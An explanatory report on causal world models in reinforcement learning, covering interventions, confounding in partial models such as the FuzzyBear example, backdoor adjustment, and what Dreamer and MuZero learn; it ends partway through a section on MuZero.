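# Causal world models in reinforcement learning and whether auxiliary causal prediction improves policies

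## World models, interventions and distribution shift: the terms needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts future observations, states, rewards or values from the past and the agent's actions. A world model is causal to the extent that its predictions hold when someone sets an action from outside, regardless of what would normally have led to that action. A model can fit its training data very well without being causal, because the data may contain correlations that do not reflect the effects of actions. The subject draws on both reinforcement learning and causal inference, the study of how to work out effects from data. The two fields often use different words for the same thing.

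### Agents, policies and returns

At each time step the environment is in some state s, which comprises everything about the present that bears on what happens next. The agent receives an observation o, picks an action a and gets a numerical reward r, and the environment moves to a new state s′. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s. The agent's task is to find a policy with a high expected return, which is the total reward from now on, usually with a discount on later rewards:

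Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17, so discounting slightly favors the faster agent. Regret is the gap between the best achievable expected return and the agent's own.

If the observation reveals the whole state, the problem is a Markov decision process, or fully observed process. A transition distribution p(s′ | s, a) and a reward function define it, and "Markov" means that the past affects the next state only through the present state and action. In a partially observed process, the observation gives the agent only partial information about the state. A robot in a building, for example, may see a door that looks like a dozen others, each requiring a different next move,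 so it has to act on its history of observations and actions or on a summary of that history. The ideal summary is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states. Computing it exactly is intractable for most problems, so in practice agents often use the memory of a recurrent neural network instead.

The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the actions in the training data. It may be an earlier version of the agent's own policy, or the policy of a human driver or another program. In online learning, the agent collects its own data by acting as it learns. In offline learning, it has only a fixed set of records from the behaviour policy and cannot try other actions.

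### World models and what they are for

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write a world model as a learned distribution

p_θ(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ),

where θ stands for the learned parameters and s is usually a compressed internal vector that an encoder network computes from the history. They list what separates a world model from any other predictor. It takes the action as an input. It can run for many steps, each output serving as the next input, which yields an imagined trajectory or "rollout". And its predictions serve some decision. An ordinary weather forecast rolls forward and informs decisions, but it has no slot for an action and so does not qualify.

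An agent can use such a model to plan each action as it goes. It tries out candidate action sequences in the model, scores the results, takes the first step of the best sequence and plans again. It can easily switch to a new reward without relearning the dynamics, but planning this way is slow. Exhaustive search to depth d takes time proportional to (number of states × number of actions)^d, which is about a hundred million paths for ten states, four actions and a depth of five. Practical systems therefore sample or prune. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, does this with a learned model.

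The model can also generate training data. The agent improves its policy on imagined trajectories in the background and can then act quickly, without search. Ha and Schmidhuber popularized this approach in deep learning. According to Zidan and colleagues, they compressed video frames of 64 × 64 pixels into vectors of 32 numbers, trained a controller inside the learned simulation and transferred it to the actual task. The Dreamer family of agents also uses this approach. Its main appeal is that the agent needs less real experience, since agents without a model may need millions of frames to learn an Atari game. The danger is that the policy reaches situations for which there are no data, where the model's predictions are unreliable, and learns to exploit the model's mistakes.

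Finally, a world model may serve only to shape the features the policy uses. The predictor and the policy share some layers of a neural network, and the prediction error enters training as an auxiliary loss, an objective besides the reward. The agent does not use the predictions when it acts, so learning to predict can improve the policy only through the features learned in the shared layers.

The expression p(s′ | s, a) is ambiguous. It can describe what tended to follow action a in the recorded data, or what follows if the agent now takes a under its own policy. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) points out that the textbook definition of a Markov decision process includes one transition table but doesn't specify which of these it contains. Distinguishing them requires a description of how the actions were chosen.

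### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model provides that description. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, it has a set of endogenous variables, which are the ones inside the model, and a set of background variables, which stand for every outside influence. Each endogenous variable has a mechanism, the rule that produces it from its direct causes and its share of the background:

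vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ).

Here pa ("parents") stands for the direct causes and u for the background variables. The arrow means that the left side takes its value from the right side, never the reverse. The randomness comes from a probability distribution over the background variables. The causal graph has a node for each endogenous variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first is an input to the second's mechanism, but it doesn't specify the functions.

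A garden makes a convenient example. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, take it over from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and it shrinks easily to three variables: the season T, the sprinkler D and the slipperiness of the path S. The season affects the sprinkler, because the gardener runs it in dry months. It also affects the path, through rain. The sprinkler wets the path. So the arrows are T → D, T → S and D → S, and the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents:

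P(t, d, s) = P(t) · P(d | t) · P(s | d, t).

Now suppose a visitor turns the sprinkler on without regard to the season. The do-operator represents this. Writing do(D = d), or do(d) for short, means replacing the mechanism of D with the constant d and leaving every other mechanism alone. The arrow T → D disappears, since the season no longer has any influence on the sprinkler, while T → S and D → S remain. The general rule is the truncated factorisation, which Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, give in compact form:

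P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), the product running over all variables not in X,

for any assignment of values v that agrees with x, and zero for any that does not. In words: write down the full product, then strike out the factors of the variables that somebody has set. The rule assumes that the graph includes every common cause of the variables in it.

For the garden, intervening and merely observing give

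P(t, s | do(d)) = P(t) · P(s | d, t)

P(t, s | d) = P(t | d) · P(s | d, t).

The only difference is between P(t) and P(t | d), but it can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example, half the days are in the dry season, and the sprinkler runs on 90% of those and on 10% of the rest. In the dry season, the path is slippery with probability 0.6 if the sprinkler is on and 0.1 if it is off. In the wet season, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. A diary of this garden would show a slippery path on 63% of sprinkler days and 73% of other days, which wrongly suggests that the sprinkler makes the path less slippery. Turning the sprinkler on by hand, regardless of season, gives a slippery path with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 75%, and keeping it off gives 45%. A predictor trained on the diary without the season column would correctly learn the first pair of percentages, but deciding whether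 to run the sprinkler requires the second pair. The season is a confounder here, a variable that influences both action and outcome and is missing from the model's inputs.

Fitting the joint distribution perfectly does not solve this problem by itself. The same three-variable distribution also factorises as P(s) · P(d | s) · P(t | d, s), which corresponds to a graph whose arrows run backwards from the path. This factorisation is statistically correct, but removing the factor for D leaves a model that predicts a slippery path 68% of the time whatever anyone does to the sprinkler. Kaddour and colleagues use their own version of the garden example to make the general point that a factorisation can be right for inference from passive data and wrong about interventions, and that choosing between two such graphs depends on causal knowledge.

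The do-operator also covers agents whose actions depend on what they observe. The intervention do(π) replaces the mechanism that chooses actions with a policy π, which may take the observed state as input. The behaviour policy can then be treated as the mechanism that chose actions when the data were produced, which an agent replaces with its own policy when it takes control.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

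Causal questions come in three levels, and driving supplies an example of each.

An observational question concerns what one fact indicates about another. For example, if the car ahead has its brake lights on, how likely is a queue round the bend? This probability is written P(y | x), and passive records are enough to estimate it.

An interventional question is about the result of an action, such as whether a car will stop in time if the driver brakes hard now. The probability of outcome y if we take action x is written P(y | do(x)). Records of other people's braking may help, but people brake hard mostly when they are already in trouble, so hard braking and collisions may well be positively correlated in the data even though braking prevents collisions.

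A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular past episode if the action had been different. For example, would a driver who braked hard and did not crash have crashed otherwise? Bareinboim and colleagues write this as P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y under action x, given that x′ and y′ in fact occurred. The action changes, but everything chance contributed to the episode, such as the state of the road and the other driver's reaction time, must stay the same. In a structural causal model, this means holding the background values fixed. Answering such a question generally requires the model's functions as well as a graph with probabilities attached.

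The world-model literature uses these terms more loosely. Zidan and colleagues count an agent's question "What would happen if I turned left instead of right?" as counterfactual reasoning. In the terms above, the question is interventional, because the agent has not yet turned and there is no episode to hold fixed. The distinction matters in practice because an agent choosing its next move needs interventional answers and may never need counterfactual ones.

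### Three kinds of shift

A model or policy that works in training can fail when conditions change, depending on what changed. For example, a robot that has learned to push a block to a target on a table may still succeed after some changes but fail after others.

A policy shift is a change in how actions are chosen while the environment stays the same. For example, an engineer might replace a controller that pushes a block slowly with one that pushes it fast, leaving the table, the block and the starting positions unchanged.

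If instead the controller stays the same but someone places the block near the edge, where it never was in training, the result is a state shift. The states, or the combinations of familiar features, are different, but friction and gravity work as before.

Polishing the table makes the same push on the same block in the same place move the block further. This is a mechanism shift, a change in one or more of the environment's rules.

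Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give these distinctions a formal footing by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

The polished table changes p(s′ | s, a). A new starting position changes p(s) at the beginning of the episode. Mechanism shifts also include changes in the reward rule (the last factor) or the robot's camera (the second). A mechanism shift depends on whether a rule changes, not on whether the scene looks different. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell at every step. The scene is never the same twice, but there is no shift until the obstacles start to follow a different rule.

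They define distribution shift more strictly for policies than this report does. They count a change to a policy only if it affects how the policy is executed, for instance when rounding its numbers to lower precision alters its actions. An ordinary update to a learned policy does not count, because no generating mechanism has changed. This is sensible for testing a policy's robustness. But for a world model fitted to the old controller's records, switching to a new controller changes what the model has to predict, so the switch needs a name. It also tends to lead to unfamiliar states, because fast pushes send the block to places where slow ones never did.

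Robustness to one of these changes is poor evidence of robustness to another. Wibowo and colleagues tested three standard algorithms in small grid worlds and also compared published benchmark results. The ranking of methods varied with the component that changed, so a result about "distribution shift" is hard to interpret unless we know which component changed.

Richens and Everitt treat changes of this kind as interventions, including soft interventions, which give a variable a new conditional distribution instead of a constant value. Each shift then replaces one factor of the product and leaves the others unchanged. If a learned model factors the distribution the same way the environment does, polishing the table should require correcting only the friction term. This is the main reason to expect causal models to transfer well to new conditions, but it is weaker than it may look, because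 even a perfect causal model of the dry table gives wrong predictions on the polished one until the agent learns, or is told, that the friction has changed.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that training an agent to predict causal effects, or causal facts such as which variable influences which, helps it make better decisions when conditions change. This is true only if three separate links hold, and there is a different kind of evidence for each.

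One requirement is that causal training produces a better causal model. It may not, because a network can reach a low loss on causal questions by exploiting some regularity in the training set, and passive data may not contain the answer at all, as the garden example shows. Evidence of a better model comes from measures of structure and effects, such as how many arrows of the true graph a method recovers, or how close its estimate of P(y | do(a)) is to the result of an actual intervention.

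The better causal model must then have lower prediction error after a shift. The result may differ between a new controller, a new block position and a slippery table. The model also has to be compared with a good alternative, because a model with no causal structure may predict just as well if it was trained on sufficiently varied pushes.

Last, better prediction has to give higher return, which some theory supports. Murphy describes a result for an agent that alternates between fitting a model and improving a policy inside it. If the model is accurate on the final policy's trajectories, and no other policy does much better inside the model, then the final policy's shortfall from the optimal policy in the real environment is bounded. The bound loosens as the remaining errors grow, and as the states the optimal policy visits in the real environment differ more from those it visits in the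 model.

The link between a model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy is much less secure when the model has limited capacity. Murphy describes this problem as "objective mismatch", because training optimizes the model for accuracy on everything it observes, while control depends on only a few things. A network that predicts images may use its capacity on the background, which fills most of the pixels, and predict poorly the small moving object that decides the outcome. A model with lower average error can even lead to a worse choice. Suppose a robot can make one of two pushes, with true returns of 10 and 4. If its model predicts 20 and 14, each prediction is off by 10, but the robot still picks the better push. If its model predicts 6 and 7, the errors are only 4 and 3, but the robot picks the worse push, with a regret of 6.

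## When the prediction for an action differs from the effect of taking it

A world model trained on recorded data learns P(s′ | h, a), while a planner needs P(s′ | h, do(a)). Here h is everything the model takes in besides the action, whether a full state, a history or a compressed summary. The two predictions are equal if h covers everything that influenced both the action and the outcome, and if the behaviour policy had some chance of trying every action the planner will consider.

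### Deriving the equality

Let u stand for whatever else bears on the next state and is already settled when the agent acts, such as the weight of a block that a robot is about to push. Averaging over u gives

P(s′ | h, a) = Σᵤ P(s′ | h, u, a) · P(u | h, a)

P(s′ | h, do(a)) = Σᵤ P(s′ | h, u, a) · P(u | h).

As in the garden, only one factor differs. In the first line the action is a clue to u, because the behaviour policy may have had a reason for choosing it. In the second line somebody set the action from outside, so it carries no information about u. Bayes' rule gives the size of the clue:

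P(u | h, a) = P(u | h) · π(a | h, u) / π(a | h),

where π is the behaviour policy and π(a | h) is its average over u. If the behaviour policy chose its actions from h alone, perhaps with some independent randomness, then the fraction is 1 and the two predictions are the same.

Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *WhatIf*, prove a version of this for robots that handle objects, where u includes masses and friction that no sensor measures. Their proof shows that hidden information makes a prediction uncertain but biases it only if it also influenced the behaviour policy. If the controller that collected the data did not know a block's weight, the model's forecast for each push is still right on average. Suppose instead that a human operator could feel the weight and pushed heavy blocks harder, but the records omit the weight. Hard pushes in the data then tend to be on heavy blocks, so the model underestimates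 how far a hard push would move an ordinary block.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) lists the conditions under their statistical names. Consistency means that the outcome recorded after an action is the one the action would also produce if set from outside. Conditional exchangeability means that, given h, the behaviour policy's choice is independent of what each action would have led to. Positivity means that π(a | h) is above zero for every relevant pair of h and a.

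Without positivity, P(s′ | h, a) is undefined, although a neural network will still output some number for it. Yu proves that this failure is separate from confounding by constructing pairs of environments that produce identical data but differ in the effect of an action. In one pair, the behaviour policy never takes that action, so even complete inputs would not reveal its effect. In another, the policy takes every action, but h omits a variable that influenced both the action and the outcome, so trying more actions does not by itself remove the confounding.

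The prediction for an action can be wrong even if the behaviour policy sometimes takes that action. *AnyGoal* (2026) describes how a network can fit the data by ignoring its action input and predicting whatever usually comes next, if the policy does nearly the same thing every time it is in a given state. Changing the action then barely changes the prediction.

### FuzzyBear: breaking the equality by removing an input

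*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) uses a tiny environment to show how the prediction for an action can differ from the effect of taking it. An agent goes into a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. In a variant called AvoidFuzzyBear, the agent can also stay home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. The best policy in the forest is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which gives an average reward of 0.5, so the agent should stay home.

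Suppose the model takes in the starting state and the two actions, "go to the forest" and "hug", and predicts the final reward without representing the encounter in between. This is a partial model, meaning it doesn't take in or generate everything the policy observed. Such models are useful because generating a camera image at every step of a plan is slow, and most of the image is irrelevant to the decision. Rezende and colleagues count MuZero as a partial model.

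Let the training data come from an agent that hugged 90% of the teddies it met and 10% of the grizzlies. The model learns from the hugs on record, and most of those involved teddies:

P(teddy | go, hug) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Its prediction for going and hugging is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. An agent that goes and hugs whatever it meets actually gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25. Since 0.85 is more than the 0.6 for staying home, the planner wrongly leaves. If the agent carries out the plan blindly, its regret is 0.35. If it looks at the bear and reacts perfectly, its regret is still 0.1, because it should have stayed home.

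The bear is the confounder. The old policy could observe it, but the model's inputs omit it. More data or a larger network won't help, because 0.85 is the correct answer to the observational question.

The error also grows as the old policy improves. If that policy made the right choice with probability q whichever bear it faced, the model predicts a reward of 1.5q − 0.5 for going and hugging. This is correct at q = 0.5, where the policy in effect ignored the bear. The prediction passes 0.6 when q is about 0.73, and at q = 1 the model predicts a reward of 1 with certainty.

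The same bias occurs in current methods that have no explicit world model. Some robot-learning systems train a critic, a network that estimates future return, on short sequences of actions called chunks. Li, Park and Levine (2025), in *Decoupled Q-Chunking*, note that the usual estimate for a chunk is unbiased if its actions did not depend on the states reached during the chunk. Data from an agent that reacts to what it sees generally violate this condition. They measure the violation by replaying the recorded actions regardless of the states that result, then comparing the resulting distribution of states and actions with the one in the data. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and chunks of five actions, a gap of 0.01 between the distributions can shift the estimated value by up to about 17 on a scale that runs to 100, according to a bound they show is tight.

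Choosing the chunk the critic rates highest makes the problem worse, because the critic does not distinguish a lucky success from one that the original agent achieved by reacting. In Li and colleagues' method, the critic evaluates long chunks but the agent commits only to short ones, so it can respond sooner to what happens. The method beat earlier ones on the hardest tasks of OGBench, a benchmark for learning from fixed data. In FuzzyBear, this is like letting the agent look at the bear before hugging it. It reduces the harm from a bad estimate but does not correct the estimate.

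### The repair

One remedy is to collect data with a policy that ignores the bear. This works in FuzzyBear, but in a complex environment random behaviour would need an enormous amount of data to reach the interesting states. Another is to have the model generate each full observation, including the bear, and feed it back in as an input. This is correct for any policy, but it loses the speed that made partial models attractive. A third is to reweight the data to match the new policy, but this requires refitting the model for every policy and gives very noisy estimates when the new policy differs much from the old one.

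Rezende and colleagues use a method that requires less computation. They add one input, a variable z, chosen so that the situation affects the policy's action only through z. The intended action is a convenient choice for z. Many agents first pick an action and then, with a small probability ε, replace it with a random one to explore. The bear influences the intended action, but once we know that intention, the executed action gives no further information about the bear.

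The data then come from the product P(u) · P(z | u) · P(a | z) · P(y | u, a), where u is the bear, a the executed action and y the reward. Setting a from outside deletes the factor P(a | z). For each z, summing the remaining factors over u gives

Σᵤ P(u) · P(z | u) · P(y | u, a) = P(z) · Σᵤ P(u | z) · P(y | u, a) = P(z) · P(y | z, a).

The last step uses the fact that a carries no information about u once z is known. Summing over z gives the rule called backdoor adjustment:

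P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(y | z, a).

The name refers to the path that leads backwards from the action to the confounder and on to the outcome, which z blocks. The garden calculation was an instance of this rule, with the season in the place of z. The rule extends to a new policy ψ that chooses a after looking at z:

P(y | do(ψ)) = Σ_z P(z) Σₐ ψ(a | z) · P(y | z, a).

Every term on the right except ψ can come from recorded experience. The agent stores its intended action along with the executed one. The model learns to predict the intended action, and to predict rewards from both actions. When planning, the model samples an intended action from its prediction, lets the new policy choose an action in response, and updates its internal state with both before the next step.

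For the forest, the repaired model learns the following. The table treats 90% and 10% as the rates of intended hugs.

| Intended action | How often | Chance of a teddy | Value of hugging | Value of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hug | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Run | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |

Hugging regardless of the intention has a value of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, the interventional value that the original model did not predict. If the agent leaves home, its best plan is to follow the intention, which gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. This is less than the 0.6 for staying home, so the agent stays.

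Exploration is essential here because without it, the executed action always equals the intended one. The data would then contain no case of hugging after an intention to run, and so no evidence for the −0.35 in the table.

Using the agent's entire internal state as z would give the model more information than using its intended action, but the state is much harder to predict and full of irrelevant detail. An intended action has only a few possible values, which also keeps a search tree small. However, with the intended action as z, the model can evaluate only policies that depend on the starting state, the actions and z, so it cannot evaluate a policy that responds directly to the bear. If staying home gave a reward of 0.45, the best decision would be to go to the forest and react perfectly for 0.5, but a planner using this model would value the forest at only 0.425 and stay home. Rezende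 and colleagues address this by also improving the policy in the forest and retraining the model on the new data.

### How well the repair worked

Without training a model, Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated the model that each would produce with unlimited data, so any error had to come from the model's design. The better the policy, the more over-optimistic the ordinary partial model became. The repaired model's planned value was never below the value of the policy that supplied the data, and it was always achievable in the real environment. Even very bad policies were useful, because when an agent always intends the wrong action, the planner can do the opposite. On AvoidFuzzyBear, planning with the repaired model led to staying home for all 500 policies.

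With trained networks, the results on AvoidFuzzyBear were similar. A search three levels deep consistently chose the forest with the ordinary model, while the causally correct models solved the task. The error affected a MuZero-style search less. In another experiment, the agent's past behaviour was right 90% of the time in the forest, as in the example above, and a new policy was trained entirely inside the model. Over 50 runs, the ordinary model predicted a reward above 0.6 for its policy, but the policy received less. The policy trained in the repaired model achieved the optimal reward, and the model predicted that reward correctly.

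MiniPacman is a small maze game with ghosts that move at random. All the models learned from the same pretrained policy's data, so differences in exploration can't explain the results. The ordinary partial model again led to clearly lower reward. With the repaired model, the search found a much better policy than the pretrained one. This is the best evidence that the repair raises return outside a problem designed to show the flaw, though it comes from one simple game.

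The 3D T-maze experiment tested only prediction. An agent walks down a corridor to a junction, with food on the left or the right at random. A trained agent turns towards the food it sees, so in its records a left turn usually ends at food. After three frames that did not reveal where the food was, the ordinary model predicted food too often. The repaired model predicted it about half the time, which is correct. Later in training, however, the policy became nearly deterministic, and the repaired model became over-optimistic too. Rezende and colleagues say that continued random exploration would prevent this. Adding z is not enough if the behaviour policy stops trying alternatives, which is a failure of positivity.

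All these tests change the policy but not the environment, and Rezende and colleagues state that their method does not address other interventions. Suppose that grizzlies come to make up 80% of the bears. Following the old intentions is now worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.14, but the repaired model, which is causally correct for policy shifts, still wrongly predicts 0.425 after this mechanism shift.

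### Modelling the environment or modelling the whole stream

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) draws a wider distinction that covers the bear problem, separating models by what they take as given. A model of the environment channel takes actions as inputs and predicts the observations that follow, for any actions. A model of the joint process takes no actions as inputs and predicts the whole stream of actions and observations that a particular agent and its environment produce together. In the joint stream of the 90% agent, a hug in the forest is followed by an average reward of 0.85. A joint model that predicts this is accurate, but it is a mistake to use it as a model of how the environment responds to actions.

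A joint model of a controller and its environment can also be far simpler than a model of the environment alone. In an example from Baltieri and colleagues, one action resets a hidden bit at random, another holds it unchanged, and each observation gives a noisy reading of it. Evidence about the bit can accumulate without limit while it is held, so a complete model of the environment needs infinitely many states. But their controller never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it, so five states are enough to predict everything the controller and environment will do together. A compact model that predicts an agent's experience perfectly may therefore have no basis for predicting what happens if the agent acts differently. The mathematical construction marks such cases as unsupported with a special symbol, whereas an ordinary network outputs a prediction without warning.

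Sequence models that generate both actions and observations, as a language model generates words, face this problem when they start to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns the joint distribution of the expert's choices and their results. The model then plays without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random, treats its pick as if it were the expert's, and predicts the prize with probability 1, although the true probability is 1/2. The paper's remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions and only the observations as evidence, which requires knowing the causal structure.

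Joint models can still be useful. If the player could see which box held the prize, conditioning on the choice and intervening on it would give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues note that rich observations often reveal what the expert knew, which limits the difference between the two answers. Yu shows that an exact joint model determines P(y | h, a) for every action with positive probability, and that P(y | h, a) is also the interventional prediction under the conditions at the start of this section.

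How the system uses the model still matters. Some robot systems predict a likely future and then infer the action that goes with it. Applied to an exact model of the demonstrations, that procedure gives

Σ_y P(y | h) · P(a | h, y) = P(a | h),

which is just the demonstrator's own distribution of actions, mistakes included. To improve on the demonstrator, the system has to fix each candidate action in turn, predict its result and compare.

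Accuracy on recorded trajectories is weak evidence that a model is fit for planning. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about recent video-based world models and proposes testing them on different actions from the same history. Such tests require someone to take the alternative actions, and sometimes observational data can't substitute for doing so. Yu constructs a family of one-step problems with two actions in which any learner with only observational data, even an unlimited amount, has positive regret in the worst case. A single informative intervention makes zero regret possible.

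## What Dreamer and MuZero predict

Dreamer and MuZero are the best-known agents that learn a world model with deep neural networks. Dreamer's model learns to reproduce what the agent will observe, and the agent trains on the experience it generates. MuZero's model learns to predict only the rewards, values and promising actions that its search uses. Both models take the agent's action as an input, so the conditions derived above determine whether their predictions hold when someone sets that action from outside.

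### DreamerV3

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of Dreamer. It has a world model, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates returns, and all three learn while the agent interacts with its environment. It did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data.

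The world model is a recurrent state-space model. It keeps a memory m, which summarizes the past, and a code c, a set of discrete variables that describes the present observation o. At each step,

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

cₜ ~ q(cₜ | mₜ, oₜ)

ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | mₜ).

The first line updates the memory with the previous code and action. In the second, an encoder samples the code from the memory and the observation. In the third, a predictor predicts the code from the memory alone, so the model can keep running without real observations. Other networks use the memory m and the code c to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation, which is often an image.

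Training minimizes three losses together. The prediction loss is the negative log-probability that the model gave to the actual observation, reward and continuation. The dynamics loss measures the mismatch between q and p, as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and adjusts only the predictor. The representation loss measures the same mismatch but adjusts only the encoder, so that codes become easier to predict. It has a weight of 0.1, against 1 for the others, because weighting it too heavily would make the encoder discard information. For the same reason, both mismatch losses stop affecting training when they fall below 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

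The actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts. Starting from a state the agent actually visited, the actor picks an action, the model updates its memory and draws a new code, and the cycle repeats for up to 16 steps. The critic estimates the return beyond that point. This estimate matters because, with Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 16 steps away is still worth 95% of an immediate one. In the real environment, the agent samples its actions from the actor and does not plan ahead.

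This design nearly guarantees interventional prediction for the agent's own actions. The actor's only inputs are m and c, which the model also receives, so the model has all the information that influenced the choice. The model also samples each new code before the actor responds to it. In FuzzyBear, an accurate Dreamer model would produce a teddy in half of its rollouts and a grizzly in the rest, and the actor would then decide whether to hug.

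This argument has gaps. Much of the training data comes from earlier versions of the actor, which responded to the output of earlier versions of the encoder. If the encoder has since stopped recording some detail that the old actor used, that detail becomes a confounder. Training the encoder to reconstruct the image makes this less likely, but omitting a small detail adds little to the loss. The actor also has to keep trying alternative actions. Its objective includes a small bonus for randomness, but this doesn't ensure that the data contain enough examples of rare actions.

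Reconstruction is also important for return. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reconstruction error or the reward and value errors from shaping the model's internal features. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstruction, whereas most earlier agents learned their features mainly from rewards and values.

### Dreamer 4

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer. Their agent, Dreamer 4, has 2 billion parameters and learned Minecraft offline from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

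One part of the network compresses video frames. Another generates the next frame from past compressed frames and actions, starting with random noise and cleaning it up in four passes. Its training objective, "shortcut forcing", teaches it to make one large clean-up step match the result of two smaller ones. The network then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, training on imagined rollouts improves the policy while the world model stays fixed.

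Some design choices guard against causal errors. The policy receives its current task as input, but the part of the network that predicts frames has no access to the task. Otherwise the model could learn that a player whose task is to get iron tends to end up with iron, and predict success whatever the actions. Half of the training clips were chosen because the player accomplished a task in them. Hafner and colleagues did not train the dynamics on these clips, because doing so would make the model predict success too often.

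To test how well the models predict the effects of actions, a person tried 16 tasks inside each one, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person could complete 14 in Dreamer 4 and 5 in the large version of Oasis, the best earlier model tested. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often generated a large structure that the player had not built. This looks like observational prediction, since people who place a few blocks usually place more. Hafner and colleagues describe it only as a failure to understand the game's mechanics.

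The agent's results in the actual game are further evidence. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. An imitation agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 made the pickaxe in 11%. Training in imagination also consistently improved on Dreamer 4's own imitation policy, so the model's predictions were useful for a policy other than the players'. However, the training objective limited the policy shift by penalizing large departures from imitation.

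The argument for DreamerV3 doesn't apply to human data. Dreamer 4's context covers only 9.6 seconds, while a player may remember a cave from several minutes ago. If players dig towards caves they remember, digging will look more productive in the recordings than it would be for an agent without that knowledge.

### MuZero

MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi without being given a simulator of the rules for its search. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, describe its three learned functions. The first turns the current state into a hidden state x₀. The other two then run entirely on hidden states:

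(xₖ₊₁, r̂ₖ) = g(xₖ, aₜ₊ₖ)

(p̂ₖ, v̂ₖ) = f(xₖ).

In MuZero, g predicts the next hidden state and the reward, and f predicts the policy (a distribution over good actions) and the value (the expected return). In training, MuZero feeds the recorded actions from a stretch of real experience through g and compares the predicted rewards, policies and values with targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The policy target is the share of visits that the search gave each action. The value target is the sum of the next n discounted rewards plus a discounted estimate from a later search. No loss requires a hidden state to resemble the observation, or even the hidden state that MuZero would compute from the next real observation.

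To choose an action, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures in the model. At each node, the search follows the action with the highest value of

Q(x, a) + C · p̂(a | x) · √N(x) / (1 + N(x, a)),

where Q is the average value found so far for the action, N(x, a) is how often the search has tried it, N(x) is the total number of tries at the node, and C starts at about 1.25. The second term favors actions that the learned policy recommends and the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new node, it takes the predicted value and averages it into the nodes above. The agent then favors the action with the most visits.

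### Value equivalence

A theory called value equivalence explains why such a sparse model may be enough. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, call a model properly value equivalent for a set of policies Π if

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every state s and every policy π in Π,

where v is the value in the environment and ṽ the value in the model. They prove that if Π contains every deterministic policy, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The model may nevertheless be wrong about everything that does not affect value. If a television is playing while a robot pushes a block, the model can give the picture on the screen any dynamics at all.

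A value-equivalent model may get the consequences of actions wrong. Suppose the left corridor leads to a kitchen and the right one to a study, and the episode ends with the same reward in either room. A model that swaps the two rooms is properly value equivalent and supports perfect decisions, but it has the causal structure wrong. If someone then removes the reward from the study, updating the model's reward for "study" will send the agent down the wrong corridor.

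Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on a measure of this kind of error. The guarantee of optimal planning still requires Π to include every deterministic policy, because any policy left out could be the best one, and the model may undervalue it. MuZero's data, however, come only from policies it has followed.

### How MuZero copes with a flawed model

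According to Rezende and colleagues, a deterministic partial model such as MuZero's is causally correct in deterministic environments, or when it simulates the policy that collected the data. In an environment with chance events, its predictions for a new policy can be confounded, as in FuzzyBear.

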